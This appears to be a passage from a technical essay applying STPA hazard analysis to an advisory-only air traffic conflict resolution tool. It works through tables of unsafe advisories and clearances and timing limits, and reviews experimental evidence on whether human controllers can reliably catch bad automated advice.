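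This claim is about the categories, and an analyst can still leave out an entry. Someone who never thinks of traffic outside the sector will fill in all four columns and miss C. Leveson mentions a procedure by Thomas that helps by making the analyst consider every combination of the relevant conditions. For "climb A by 1,000 feet", these might be whether A and B are in conflict, whether the higher level will stay free, and whether enough time remains. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight contexts to check, and the analyst will find C when asking whether the higher level will stay free.

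Other methods classify the possibilities differently. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) used SHARD alongside STPA to analyse a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. SHARD's guide words are omission, commission, early, late and value. "Value" means that the content is wrong, which STPA covers under "provided". SHARD has no guide word for duration. It examines flows of information as well as commands, so an analyst who has drawn the resolution tool as a feedback channel could use SHARD to question the advisories early in the analysis.

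### When nobody follows the advice

The wording of the first category has changed over time. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson described it as a control action required for safety that "is not provided or is not followed". Her 2004 paper on TCAS had not mentioned following, and both *Assuring Safety of NextGen Procedures* (Fleming, Leveson and Placke, 2013) and the 2018 Handbook omit it again. In the Handbook, an action that an STPA controller provides but nobody carries out belongs to the second type of loss scenario. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) keeps the same division.

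The change in wording hardly matters for a machine that carries out commands. In her book, Leveson analyses an interlock that must cut the power when someone opens a door. Despite the wording of the first category, she leaves the case where the actuator never receives the "power off" command to the later step, which looks for causes. An analyst would find that fault under either wording.

A controller who doesn't follow an advisory may be right. Suppose a tool advises aircraft A to climb to avoid aircraft B, but the climb would send A into the path of aircraft C. Analysts turn each unsafe control action (UCA) into a constraint by inverting it, so the UCA "the air traffic controller does not follow the advisory" would become "the air traffic controller must follow the advisory". The controller would then have to send A into C's path. The phrase "required for safety" gives some protection,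 since safety never requires that climb. But safety rarely requires any particular proposal, only some clearance that keeps A and B apart. Here, B could climb instead, or A could turn.

The 2018 Handbook's wording can also mislead. It lists an actuator that receives a control action but does not respond as one reason why the action has no effect. An analyst who put an air traffic controller's refusal in that category would again be treating the air traffic controller as a faulty part.

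The refusal is easier to handle in the air traffic controller's own list of UCAs, which doesn't need a separate entry for refusing advice. If the controller refuses the climb and gives no other clearance, that is UCA-1. If the controller instead clears a descent into conflict with another aircraft, that is a different UCA, while clearing a safe turn is not a UCA.

Fleming and colleagues provide a precedent in their study of the In-Trail Procedure, which lets an aircraft over the ocean climb or descend through the level of another aircraft on the same track. Minimum separation is not violated if the crew never carries out the procedure, so Fleming and colleagues leave the table cell for that case empty. But they require the crew to act immediately once air traffic control approves, "unless it would be dangerous to do so".

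Both links still need the second type of loss scenario. A network fault could keep a good advisory from reaching the display, and another transmission could block a good clearance. The Handbook also includes the reverse case, in which something responds as if it had received a command that nobody sent. A crew with a callsign similar to A's could hear "climb" and start climbing. A list of unsafe clearances would not include this case, because the air traffic controller's clearance was correct.

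### Two linked tables

The tables include one more aircraft, D, which is flying 1,000 feet directly below A in the same direction. The separation minima allow this. Each entry has its own context, so C and D need not be present at the same time. Every entry links to H-1. Labels beginning with T refer to the tool's advisories.

| Category | Unsafe advisory | Clearance it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
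| Not provided | T-1: The tool gives no advisory while A and B are on course to lose separation | UCA-1 |
| Provided | T-2: The tool proposes "climb A by 1,000 feet" when C is about to cross A's path at the higher level | UCA-2 |
| Provided | T-3: The tool proposes "climb D by 1,000 feet" when D is directly below A | UCA-4 |
| Provided | T-4: The tool proposes "descend A by 1,000 feet" when D is directly below A | UCA-5 |
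| Provided | T-5: The tool proposes "climb A by 500 feet" when A and B are converging at the same level | UCA-6 |
| Provided | T-6: The tool displays proposals for several harmless pairs while A and B are converging | UCA-1 |
| Timing | T-7: The tool proposes "climb A by 1,000 feet" less than 120 seconds before A and B lose separation | UCA-7 |
| Timing | T-8: The tool proposes "climb A by 1,000 feet" so early that C can approach the higher level before the air traffic controller speaks | UCA-2 |
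| Timing | T-9: The tool displays "descend A" before "descend D" when D is directly below A | UCA-5 |
| Duration | T-10: The tool keeps "climb A by 1,000 feet" on the display after C has made the climb unsafe | UCA-2 |
| Duration | T-11: The tool removes "climb A by 1,000 feet" while the air traffic controller is speaking the clearance and the conflict remains | UCA-1 |

The second table lists the air traffic controller's clearances, including the three UCAs from earlier.

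| Category | Unsafe clearance | Unsafe advisories that could lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | UCA-1: The air traffic controller gives no clearance to A or B while they are on course to lose separation | T-1, T-6, T-11 |
| Provided | UCA-2: The air traffic controller clears A to climb 1,000 feet when C is about to cross A's path at the higher level | T-2, T-8, T-10 |
| Provided | UCA-4: The air traffic controller clears D to climb 1,000 feet when D is directly below A | T-3 |
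| Provided | UCA-5: The air traffic controller clears A to descend 1,000 feet when D is directly below A | T-4, T-9 |
| Provided | UCA-6: The air traffic controller clears A to climb only 500 feet when A and B are converging at the same level | T-5 |
| Timing | UCA-7: The air traffic controller begins the climb clearance to A less than 90 seconds before A and B lose separation | T-7 |
| Timing | UCA-3: The air traffic controller clears A back to its original level before A and B have safely passed each other | None needed |
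| Duration | Not applicable to a spoken climb clearance | |

The last column records one kind of cause the Handbook lists for a UCA, unsafe input from another STPA controller. The Handbook notes that the analyst will already have found such inputs when examining that controller. If the analyst has drawn the tool as feedback or other information, the first table is not formally a table of UCAs, but the analyst can still use it as a checklist for the loss scenarios.

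The tables do not match one to one. Three different advisories could lead to the climb into C's path, and each needs a different remedy. UCA-3 can occur without a bad advisory, because an air traffic controller who accepted a good proposal without learning the reason for it could later undo it. The air traffic controller could also issue any of the clearances by mistake with the tool switched off.

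### Silence and wrong proposals

T-1 is silence during a conflict. The entry must state its context because silence about a pair of aircraft that will stay apart is correct. Leveson similarly marks some cells "not hazardous" in her interlock example, such as failing to turn the power back on. The entry depends only on the traffic, while what the air traffic controller should infer from silence is a question about his or her process model. T-1 applies even if the tool is working as designed and its specification excludes the pair in question. In that case the software has no fault to repair, so the remedy may have to come from procedure.

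The "provided" category contains the most advisories, because a proposal has several parts that can be wrong. Leveson and Thomas divide this category into contexts where the action may never be safe, where its amount is insufficient or excessive, and where its direction is wrong. T-2 belongs to the first group, because C's level is occupied however the climb is flown. T-5 is insufficient, because 500 feet is half the vertical minimum. A proposal can also be excessive. If C were crossing 2,000 feet above A, a 1,000-foot climb would be safe, but a 2,000-foot climb would not. T-4 has the wrong direction.

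T-3 names the wrong aircraft. The Handbook's subdivisions do not mention this possibility, perhaps because an automatic brake has only one aircraft to act on. An analyst of air traffic control can treat the callsign as another parameter and ask what would happen if each proposal went to each nearby aircraft. Here, the climb would bring D up to A's level and leave the conflict between A and B unresolved.

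T-6 differs from the other entries because the harm doesn't depend on anyone following the advice. Each proposal may be harmless on its own, but together they can take up the time in which the air traffic controller would have noticed A and B. An analyst who assumes complete reliance would miss this, so it has to be looked for separately. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* has a comparable entry for an automated driving system that provides too much.

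### Early, late and out of order

An advisory that appears too early can be stale by the time someone uses it. Suppose the tool proposes the climb 10 seconds into the encounter, when the higher level is free. The air traffic controller reads the proposal, decides to use it, and turns to another crew. C then approaches, and the tool removes the proposal. Two minutes later the air traffic controller, relying on memory, clears A to climb. This is T-8, and removing the text from the display did not prevent it. T-10 is simpler because the outdated text is still on the display.

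Fleming and colleagues describe a similar problem in the In-Trail Procedure. Before the manoeuvre, the crew checks whether the distances and speeds meet the criteria. Their table includes the case where the crew carries out the procedure too long after that check, when the result may no longer hold.

Clearances can also be unsafe when given in the wrong order. Suppose the tool solves the conflict with two descents, and D has to go down first to make room for A. Both clearances are safe in that order, but if A goes first, it descends onto D. A display that sorts proposals by urgency could cause this by listing A's descent first, because the conflict between A and B is the urgent one. Leveson gives a comparable example from a fictional missile defence system. The commands to enable and disable firing are both legitimate, but in the wrong order they can leave the system ready to launch when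 nobody intends it.

### Does advice have a duration?

The fourth category, duration, applies only to continuous control actions. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a crew switching off the automatic brake unit, a single command with no duration. If the unit stays off too long, the problem is a late or missing "power on" command. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* marks duration as not applicable to informing the driver.

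The "stopped too soon or applied too long" category may not apply to a single chime, but text stays on a screen until something removes it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) examines software that asks a human auditor to check a suspicious solution, and one of the unsafe control actions it lists is a request that stays open too long and causes bottlenecks. The Handbook advises analysts to review every cell they have marked not applicable, which is well worth doing for an advisory.

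Withdrawing a proposal can be as dangerous as delaying it. In T-11, the proposal vanishes after the controller has said A's callsign. The controller may assume the conflict is over and cancel the clearance. If "climb B by 1,000 feet" appears in place of the first proposal, the controller might finish the clearance to A and then give the new one to B. Both aircraft would climb to the same level, and the conflict would continue 1,000 feet higher. An unstable program could cause this without displaying an unsafe proposal, by switching between two solutions that are each safe alone.

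UCA-3 is a descent clearance that comes too early, because the air traffic controller gives each clearance as a single command and needs another to send A back down. For the crew, climbing is continuous, as in Leveson's example of the fourth category, where a pilot has to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft and stops too soon. An analyst who treats a clearance as lasting until the next one could move UCA-3 to the duration row. The Handbook's comparison of continuous and discrete braking commands shows that both approaches cover the same problems.

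### How late can an advisory appear?

"Too late" can be tested only if it is defined with a number. The values below are illustrative and more conservative than those used earlier, when the tool was modelled as an STPA controller. Times are measured from the start of the encounter, when A and B are 75 nautical miles apart.

| Task | Duration | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| The air traffic controller reviews the advisory | 30 seconds | 160 seconds |
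| Radio call and readback | 15 seconds | 190 seconds |
| The crew responds | 15 seconds | 205 seconds |
| A climbs 1,000 feet | 60 seconds | 220 seconds |
| A and B would lose separation | | 280 seconds |

The tasks take 30 + 15 + 15 + 60 = 120 seconds, so the advisory must appear within the first 280 − 120 = 160 seconds. At 160 seconds, A and B are still 35 miles apart. If the tool takes 20 seconds to calculate the advisory, it must have the data by 140 seconds. The limit for the clearance is later, at 190 seconds, which gives the 280 − 190 = 90 seconds in UCA-7.

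An advisory can meet the 160-second limit and still leave the controller too little time to reject it. Suppose a controller who rejects a proposal needs another 30 seconds to work out a different climb, and the advisory appears at 150 seconds. If the controller accepts it after a full review, the clearance begins at 180 seconds, with 10 seconds to spare. If the controller rejects it, the replacement clearance begins at 210 seconds, which is 20 seconds too late. The climbing aircraft would then be about 670 feet above the other when they came within 5 miles, and would reach 1,000 feet above it just as they passed.

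For the air traffic controller to be able to refuse the advice safely, the tool has to allow 150 seconds instead of 120, and the advisory must appear within the first 130. If the tool allows only 120 seconds, the controller is permitted to reject its advice but cannot do so safely.

The limit should be in seconds rather than miles, because the distance covered in 120 seconds depends on how fast the aircraft are closing. A and B close at 15 miles a minute, so they cover 30 miles in the 120 seconds before they reach the 5-mile minimum. A pair closing at 5 miles a minute would cover only 10 miles.

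The average review time would also be a poor basis for the limit. If the average is 30 seconds, many reviews will take longer, probably those where the traffic is complicated or the air traffic controller is busy. As with pilots' responses to TCAS, the developer needs a human factors analysis, because testing the software alone can't show how long a review takes.

### Nine combinations of advice and response

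An advisory can be safe, unsafe or absent, and the air traffic controller can follow, edit or ignore it. If there is no advisory, a controller who follows the tool takes that as a reason to do nothing, and one who ignores it looks for conflicts anyway. The grid of these combinations covers cases where aircraft A and B are on course to lose separation, the controller issues any clearance on time, and the crew carries it out.

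| | Followed | Edited | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe advice | Safe | Hazardous if the edit introduces a fault | Hazardous unless the air traffic controller gives another safe clearance |
| Unsafe advice | Hazardous | Hazardous unless the edit removes every fault | Hazardous unless the air traffic controller gives another safe clearance |
| No advice | Hazardous | Not possible | Hazardous unless the air traffic controller finds the conflict and gives a safe clearance |

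The cells for following unsafe advice and relying on silence are always hazardous. Only one cell is always safe, and whether the others are hazardous depends on what the air traffic controller does next.

Rejecting safe advice is easy to overlook because people usually discuss human review as a way of catching the tool's errors. An air traffic controller who wrongly thinks that B is about to turn may reject a safe climb for A and give no clearance, or may clear A to descend instead, overlooking D. The tool's advice was safe in both cases, so a table of unsafe advisories would omit them. The second table lists them as UCA-1 and UCA-5.

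Rejecting unsafe advice is not enough either. An air traffic controller who notices C and rejects the climb avoids one conflict, but A and B are still flying toward each other. If pressing "reject" also removes the pair from the display, the correct decision could lead directly to UCA-1.

Editing a proposal can remove a fault or move it to another aircraft. Changing "climb A" to "climb B" in response to C removes the fault if the level above B will stay free. If C's path crosses both routes, the edit transfers the danger to B. The controller may also feel that editing the proposal amounts to checking it, although the tool has calculated nothing for the edited version. A tool could recalculate after each edit, which would take a few more seconds.

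### The context is the traffic, not the belief

The Handbook requires the context of a UCA to state the true condition that makes the action unsafe. It warns against substituting what an STPA controller believes. Compare UCA-2 with a faulty version of it:

- **Correct:** The air traffic controller clears A to climb 1,000 feet when C is about to cross A's path at the higher level.
- **Incorrect:** The air traffic controller clears A to climb 1,000 feet when he or she wrongly believes the higher level is free.

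The second version specifies a cause, so it leaves out the air traffic controller who never considered the level, the one who saw C but misjudged its speed, and the one who meant to clear another aircraft but said A's callsign. All three give the same unsafe clearance, and the correct version covers them. An incident investigator can also check the correct version against recorded tracks, which show where C was but not what anyone believed.

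With an advisory tool, it is easy to make a similar mistake by writing "the air traffic controller accepts an unsafe advisory". This describes the advice instead of the traffic, so the reader cannot tell what made the advisory unsafe. It also excludes an air traffic controller who decides on the same climb without the tool. In the tool's entries, "when its data do not include C" is also a cause, because T-2 would be just as unsafe if the data included C and the program gave it too little weight.

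An entry in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* shows how easily the parts become mixed. Under "provided", it lists a request for a human audit in which the auditor reports that a malicious solution was trustworthy. Sending the request was right, but the auditor's answer was wrong. The Handbook's method would examine that answer as faulty feedback or as an unsafe control action by the auditor.

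### Turning the entries into requirements

Inverting each unsafe control action (UCA) into a single constraint is rarely enough for an advisory-only tool, because the advisory passes through the software, the display and the air traffic controller's working methods. The table gives one possible set of requirements for all three.

| Entries | Tool | Display | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-1, UCA-1 | Propose a clearance for every conflicting pair at least 150 seconds before loss of separation | Mark aircraft that the tool cannot assess | Search for conflicts even when the tool shows none |
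| T-2, UCA-2 | Do not propose a level that other traffic will make unsafe | Show all traffic near the proposed level | Confirm that the level will stay free before speaking |
| T-7, UCA-7 | Calculate the latest time for a clearance | Count down to that time | Use a faster solution, such as an immediate turn, if it has passed |
| T-9, UCA-5 | Withhold the second step until D has vacated its level | Number the steps | Do not clear A to descend until D has vacated the level |
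| T-8, T-10, UCA-2 | Recheck each proposal whenever traffic data change | Mark a proposal that has become unsafe | Reread the proposal immediately before speaking |
| T-11, UCA-1 | Do not switch between equally safe solutions | Hold the text while the air traffic controller is transmitting | Complete or explicitly cancel a clearance once begun |
| UCA-3 | Calculate when A and B will have safely passed | Show how long A must stay at the new level | Keep A at the new level until then |

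UCA-2 describes the actual traffic, so simply inverting it gives the rule that the air traffic controller must not clear A to climb when C is about to cross. A controller who doesn't know about C can't follow that rule. In Leveson's interlock example, a constraint that the power must be off "when the door is open" similarly omits the case where the interlock has no information about the door's position, so she requires the power to be off whenever the door is not closed. The procedure for the climb likewise has to cover the case where the controller doesn't know whether the level will stay free, and it has to require something the controller can do with incomplete knowledge.

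Some requirements are also in tension. T-10 requires the display to remove an unsafe proposal at once, while T-11 requires it to hold the text during a transmission. If C appears halfway through the clearance, both apply. The display could keep the text in place and add a prominent warning, so that the air traffic controller knows to cancel the climb and does not mistake a blank space for a resolved conflict. An engineer who worked through only one of the two entries would probably have created the problem that the other entry addresses.

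The procedure column is the least dependable because each item relies on a busy person remembering to do something. Stefanakos and colleagues found that many hazards in their breast-screening robot came from mistimed or premature actions and from people misreading the state of the system, and they wrote requirements to reduce reliance on correct human timing. Their design can block an X-ray exposure until the patient is in position and the radiographer has approved. The resolution tool can withhold its own proposal, but it has no equivalent way to stop the air traffic controller from speaking an unsafe clearance, because it has no path to the aircraft.

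## Can the air traffic controller be relied on to catch bad advice?

A developer can argue that human review makes an advisory-only tool less critical than software that acts by itself. An unsafe proposal has no effect until an air traffic controller speaks it, so both the tool and the air traffic controller have to make a mistake. If 1 proposal in 100 is unsafe and the air traffic controller misses 1 unsafe proposal in 10, only 1 proposal in 1,000 becomes an unsafe clearance. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people in many fields increasingly regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard against the risks of AI.

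Leveson and Thomas do not accept this as a reason to shorten the analysis. Their rule is that "we cannot omit UCAs when a safeguard exists". Their example is an automatic brake unit that fails to brake after landing. They count this as a UCA even though the crew can brake manually through an independent system, because in the worst case the manual system may not work, may not be sufficient or may not suit the situation. They add that nobody would deliberately design the unit to skip braking just because the crew had another way to stop.

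By the same rule, the proposed climb into aircraft C's path stays in the table of unsafe advisories even if most air traffic controllers would notice C. That entry also led to a requirement that the display show all traffic near the proposed level, and the controller needs that display to notice C. If an analyst deleted the entry because controllers would catch the error, the display requirement could be lost with it.

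Review can still be useful under this rule. Leveson and Thomas expect engineers to identify the unsafe actions and then judge whether existing safeguards are adequate. But a worst-case method doesn't estimate how often a safeguard works. An air traffic service provider needs that estimate to choose between a better tool and better training, and has to get it from experiments.

### When the aid misses a conflict

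Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified air traffic controllers with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The experiments simulated Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own heading, altitude and speed and have the main responsibility for separation. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

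An imperfect aid can make even an experienced person worse at finding a conflict than they would be with no aid. The finding is more than twenty years old, though, and concerns one conflict under an unusual division of responsibility. It also concerns detecting conflicts, not reviewing a proposed clearance.

General Aviation News (2009) reported a larger experiment in which Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple air traffic control simulator with four levels of automation. When the automation failed, those who had used more automation were worse at detecting collisions. Sethumadhavan's explanation was that automation can leave people out of decisions, so they rely on it too much and struggle to take back control. The participants learned the task for the experiment, so experienced controllers might do better.

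*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) combined 12 studies for the FAA and estimated that people perform better with an aid than without one if the aid is right more than about 65% of the time. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the threshold is very uncertain.

A tool well above that threshold could still weaken detection of the conflicts it misses, where detection matters most, because the threshold concerns average performance. Suppose an air traffic controller working alone finds 80 of 100 conflicts, including 8 of the 10 that the tool would miss. With the tool, the air traffic controller acts on all 90 conflicts it flags but finds only 4 of the other 10. The total found rises from 80 to 94, but detection of the conflicts the tool misses falls by half.

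The percentage also depends on what the developers count. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs of aircraft, the tool correctly flagged 19 conflicts and correctly gave no alert for 931 harmless pairs, so it was right 95% of the time. If those 931 pairs are left out, it was right in 19 of 69 cases, or 28%. Rein and colleagues had this problem with Conflict Probe, FAA software that looks for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Its percentage was above their interval if they counted every correct non-alert, and below it if they counted none. Air traffic controllers generally believed that it gave too many false or nuisance alerts.

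### How often people reject good advice

People can also distrust a tool that is right. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) studied this with 16 experienced air traffic controllers. In the first week, the controllers solved conflicts by hand in 16 short traffic scenarios. Westin made these by rotating and relabelling four scenarios to get four versions of each. In the fourth week, the controllers received advisories that they believed came from automation. Half of the advisories repeated the controller's own earlier solution to that conflict, and half repeated a colleague's different solution. All the advisories were workable and safe.

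| | Share accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |
| Complex traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 seconds |
| Simpler traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 seconds |

The participants accepted 337 of 512 advisories, so they rejected about a third of the good advice. They even rejected a quarter of their own solutions, and said afterwards that they had not recognised them as replays. Westin later found that people who solved a repeated conflict by hand were consistent about broad choices, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of or behind the other, but not about details such as the exact heading. A participant may therefore have rejected an old solution because a different one seemed better that day.

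These results don't measure whether the participants could detect bad advice, because they never received any. Rejecting an advisory is also not unsafe in itself, since the participants could solve the conflict another way. But they took an average of 6.9 seconds to reject an advisory, compared with 4.7 seconds to accept one, and after a rejection they still had to find another solution.

More worryingly, participants accepted more advice when the traffic was complex, and did so slightly faster, although complex traffic gives a person more to check. Westin suggests that they may not have fully evaluated the advice under time pressure. Or they may have been grateful for the help and judged it correctly. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it included only good advice.

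The setting also differed in several ways from the use of an advisory-only tool in a real sector. All aircraft flew at the same level, traffic moved at four times normal speed, and pressing "accept" implemented the solution without a radio call. In some runs the advice took effect after 15 seconds unless the participant vetoed it, and Westin combined those runs with the others.

The difference between 75.0% and 56.6% still matters for safety because it shows that a proposal's resemblance to the air traffic controller's own habits affects acceptance when both kinds of proposal are safe. Westin warns that personalised tools can influence trust however well they perform. This concern also applies to the machine-learning tools in MAHALO, the project that built one conflict resolution tool to imitate air traffic controllers and another to find efficient solutions. Suppose a tool has learned an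 air traffic controller's habit of climbing the aircraft nearer its exit point. If it proposes such a climb without accounting for C, the proposal will look familiar, and the air traffic controller may check it less carefully. Westin's results make this plausible, but Westin did not test it.

### Pilots and the full airport

An experiment with airline pilots comes closer to testing how people handle bad advice. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, asked 32 professional pilots to choose alternative airports for flights that could not continue as planned. They divided the pilots into four groups of eight:

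- One group had a table of information about nearby airports, with no AI support.
- A second group received up to three recommended airports once the emergency began.
- A third group had continuous support, which marked possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but recommended none of them.
- The last group had continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

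In the third scenario, a power failure closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tool's top recommendation was Hanover, a plausible choice with good ground connections to Hamburg. But many other flights would also divert there, and the tool did not consider traffic. A pilot who asked air traffic control learned that Hanover was running out of capacity.

| Support | Chose Hanover | Avoided it because of traffic | Avoided it for other reasons |
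|---|---|---|---|
| No AI support | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuous support | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Only the increase from one pilot to six was statistically significant, and even that estimate is rough because each group had eight pilots. The two pilots in the recommendations group who thought of the traffic had both set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options.

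The usual excuses for overreliance mostly don't apply here. The pilots were under no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that the AI considered only what was in the table. They could also have asked about traffic. Some who asked questions learned that their company was happy with Hanover, but the group without AI support could have learned this too. The tool had made a sensible recommendation in the first scenario, which the researchers designed partly to establish trust, but a tool that usually gives good advice would build the same trust at work.

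Like aircraft C in the running example, Hanover's traffic is outside the tool's inputs and makes a reasonable-looking proposal a poor one. The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt that telling air traffic controllers "the tool ignores aircraft outside the sector" would be enough to make them look for C.

The percentages do not transfer to air traffic control. Diversions are rare, and most of these pilots had carried out only a few, whereas a controller might review several proposals an hour. With frequent use, controllers could learn where a tool goes wrong, or they could start accepting its proposals out of habit. The diversion tool also used a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand instead of machine learning, although they argue that users would find the formula about as hard to understand as a machine-learning model.

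### Fewer bad advisories, but no fewer bad clearances

If people check a better tool less carefully, some or all of the improvement can disappear. Consider 10,000 advisories from an older version of the resolution tool and 10,000 from a newer one. The numbers are invented, and the calculation is:

unsafe clearances = unsafe advisories × (1 − share caught)

| Version | Unsafe advisories | Share caught | Unsafe advisories that get through |
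|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Newer, with equally good checking | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| Newer, with weaker checking | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Newer, with much weaker checking | 20 | 30% | 14 |

The newer version makes a fifth as many errors, but if the air traffic controller's miss rate rises fivefold, from 10% to 50%, just as many errors get through. If the miss rate rises above 50%, the newer version is more dangerous in use than the older one.

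There are reasons to expect controllers to catch a somewhat smaller share of unsafe advisories with the newer version. A controller who reviews 50 advisories a shift would meet an unsafe one about every two shifts with the older version and every ten with the newer one. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people gather evidence until they have enough to intervene, and their prior beliefs affect how they interpret that evidence. Someone who expects 1 advisory in 500 to be unsafe can reasonably want stronger evidence before refusing one than someone who expects 1 in 100. Controllers also get less practice at recognising bad advice with the newer version.

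The experiments support the direction of this argument but not the specific fall from 90% to 50%. Metzger and Parasuraman compared work with and without an imperfect aid, and Sethumadhavan compared levels of automation. Zhang and colleagues found that five of eight pilots without AI support and two of eight with recommendations avoided Hanover because of traffic, which is a large difference in a tiny sample. None of these studies compared how air traffic controllers reviewed clearances proposed by a good tool and by a better one.

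Air traffic controllers could also become better at catching bad advice, depending on which type of error the developers reduce. If a newer conflict detector gives fewer false alerts, controllers may take the remaining alerts more seriously and check each one, but if it misses fewer conflicts, they might stop looking for the ones it still misses.

A provider would find it hard to settle this with a simulator trial. At the newer version's error rate, a session with 100 advisories would contain 0.2 unsafe ones on average. Testers could add more, but participants who kept seeing bad advice would probably become suspicious and check more carefully than they do at work. Small trials are also imprecise. If participants caught 9 of 10 unsafe advisories, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate would run from roughly 55% to nearly 100%.

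Records of refusals from live operations wouldn't solve the problem either, because most refusals would again be of safe advice. If air traffic controllers refused safe advisories as often as Westin's participants did, and also refused half of the newer version's unsafe ones, the records would contain about 340 safe advisories for every unsafe one.

### What an effective review needs

Experts can recognise unsafe clearances when reviewing is their only task. Carvell and colleagues asked instructors to rate recordings of human trainees and AI agents controlling simulated traffic. At least seven instructors independently assessed each of 19 half-hour scenarios. Their rankings agreed fairly well (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), and were as consistent for the agents as for the trainees. A separate assessment of the agent Hawk recorded one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation,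 although no aircraft had lost separation.

Those assessors were not responsible for the traffic and could write their reports without crews calling them. Their agreement also doesn't prove that they found every fault. The result shows that the necessary expertise exists, but an air traffic controller has to apply it while running a sector.

Even if the tool allows the 150 seconds that a safe refusal requires, a busy air traffic controller may spend them on other aircraft instead of reviewing the advice. Having enough time doesn't guarantee a review either, since the pilots who chose Hanover had plenty of time but didn't use it to ask about the traffic.

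An air traffic controller needs independent information to catch bad advice. If the tool used a wrong flight plan, checking its advice against the same plan will not reveal the error. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish between having information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. If C appears on the radar display, the controller has the information, but still has to notice C and realise that it will reach the higher level at the wrong moment. A provider that only displays the information has not necessarily made the review effective.

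To judge a proposed climb, an air traffic controller has to be able to work out, at least roughly, what would happen to A, B and C. Controllers may lose some of this ability if they spend most of their time accepting the tool's solutions. Sethumadhavan's experiment suggests a more immediate loss of awareness, but it could not measure changes over years of work. A provider could reduce the risk by scheduling periods without proposals and having controllers practise handling tool failures in a simulator.

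**Authority to refuse.** The air traffic controller must be allowed to reject advice without prior approval and be willing to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. If a manager ranked air traffic controllers by the share of advisories they accept, the rules would still allow them to refuse an advisory, but each refusal would lower their ranking. Gaube and colleagues call the extreme case an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it.

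### Explanations and displayed confidence

Designers often have the tool explain its advice to help reviewers. Zhang and colleagues describe mixed results in earlier research. One group of researchers found that explanations reduced overreliance under certain conditions, but explanations can also encourage blind trust, even among experts. A likely reason for this trust is that people do not think carefully about the extra information. An explanation such as "B at same level, 280 seconds" is true and relevant, and may make the climb more convincing, but it does not show that C is approaching.

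Westin tested a more informative display with nine trainee air traffic controllers. They understood it better than a simpler version, but it did not change the effect of matching advice to a participant's own style. It did lead them to solve conflicts with more speed changes and more combinations of speed and heading changes. So a display can affect which clearance a person prefers before the tool proposes one.

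Marks on a display can also mislead. In the Hamburg scenario, the diversion tool highlighted slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin. Many pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they did not consider the runway condition critical, and one said it made him look more closely at Hanover. The same highlights would have been useful if the runways had been dangerous. With the resolution tool, a red mark on a safe level could steer an air traffic controller toward an unsafe one.

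Displaying the tool's confidence has a better record. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which seeing an AI's confidence helped people rely on it when it was right and not when it was wrong. This works only if the figure is well calibrated, so that about 90 of every 100 proposals marked "90%" turn out to be safe. A tool that is well calibrated overall may still give misleading figures in particular cases. If it has no data on C, it may give the climb the same 90% that the climb would deserve if C were absent. The air traffic controllers interviewed for SafeOPS also found percentages hard to interpret.

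Some designs make users think before they see the tool's recommendation. The tool might withhold it until the user has made an initial choice, or impose a short wait. Zhang and colleagues report that such measures are effective but that users dislike them. A controller could use a 20-second wait to choose a clearance independently, but the wait would make a proposal arrive too late if it was already close to its latest safe time.

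Zhang and colleagues reviewed research on recommendations, and nearly all of it used simple, artificial tasks and participants without professional expertise. It suggests designs worth testing, but a provider cannot assume that the results would hold for air traffic controllers.

### The 2026 oversight framework in the control room

Gaube and colleagues turn these conditions into a general framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar on human oversight. Air traffic control is one of its four worked cases. They count each decision to accept or override an AI suggestion as oversight, but they do not make the controller responsible for all oversight.

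| Layer | People | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Air traffic controllers and their supervisors | Judge each output, and override it or disable the function if necessary |
| Systemic | Experienced air traffic controllers, safety engineers and developers | Examine logs, replay incidents, find repeated errors and change the system |
| Compliance | Auditors and compliance officers | Check that the organisation follows the rules, and require corrections |

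At the real-time layer, an air traffic controller may accept, override or modify a recommendation. The air traffic controller may also ask a pilot, supervisor or colleague to verify it, turn off a particular function when the risk is high, or report the problem to technical staff. Gaube and colleagues identify workload and unclear responsibilities between air traffic controllers and supervisors as reasons this oversight might fail. They also list the error in the running example, a proposal that solves one conflict but introduces another, among the tool's possible faults.

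The framework is a way to document and question an arrangement. It includes a completed template for air traffic control but no measurement of how many errors anyone caught. It sets no minimum review time, and most of the options take longer than accepting the advice. For example, asking a supervisor about C may be sensible with four minutes left but impossible with one.

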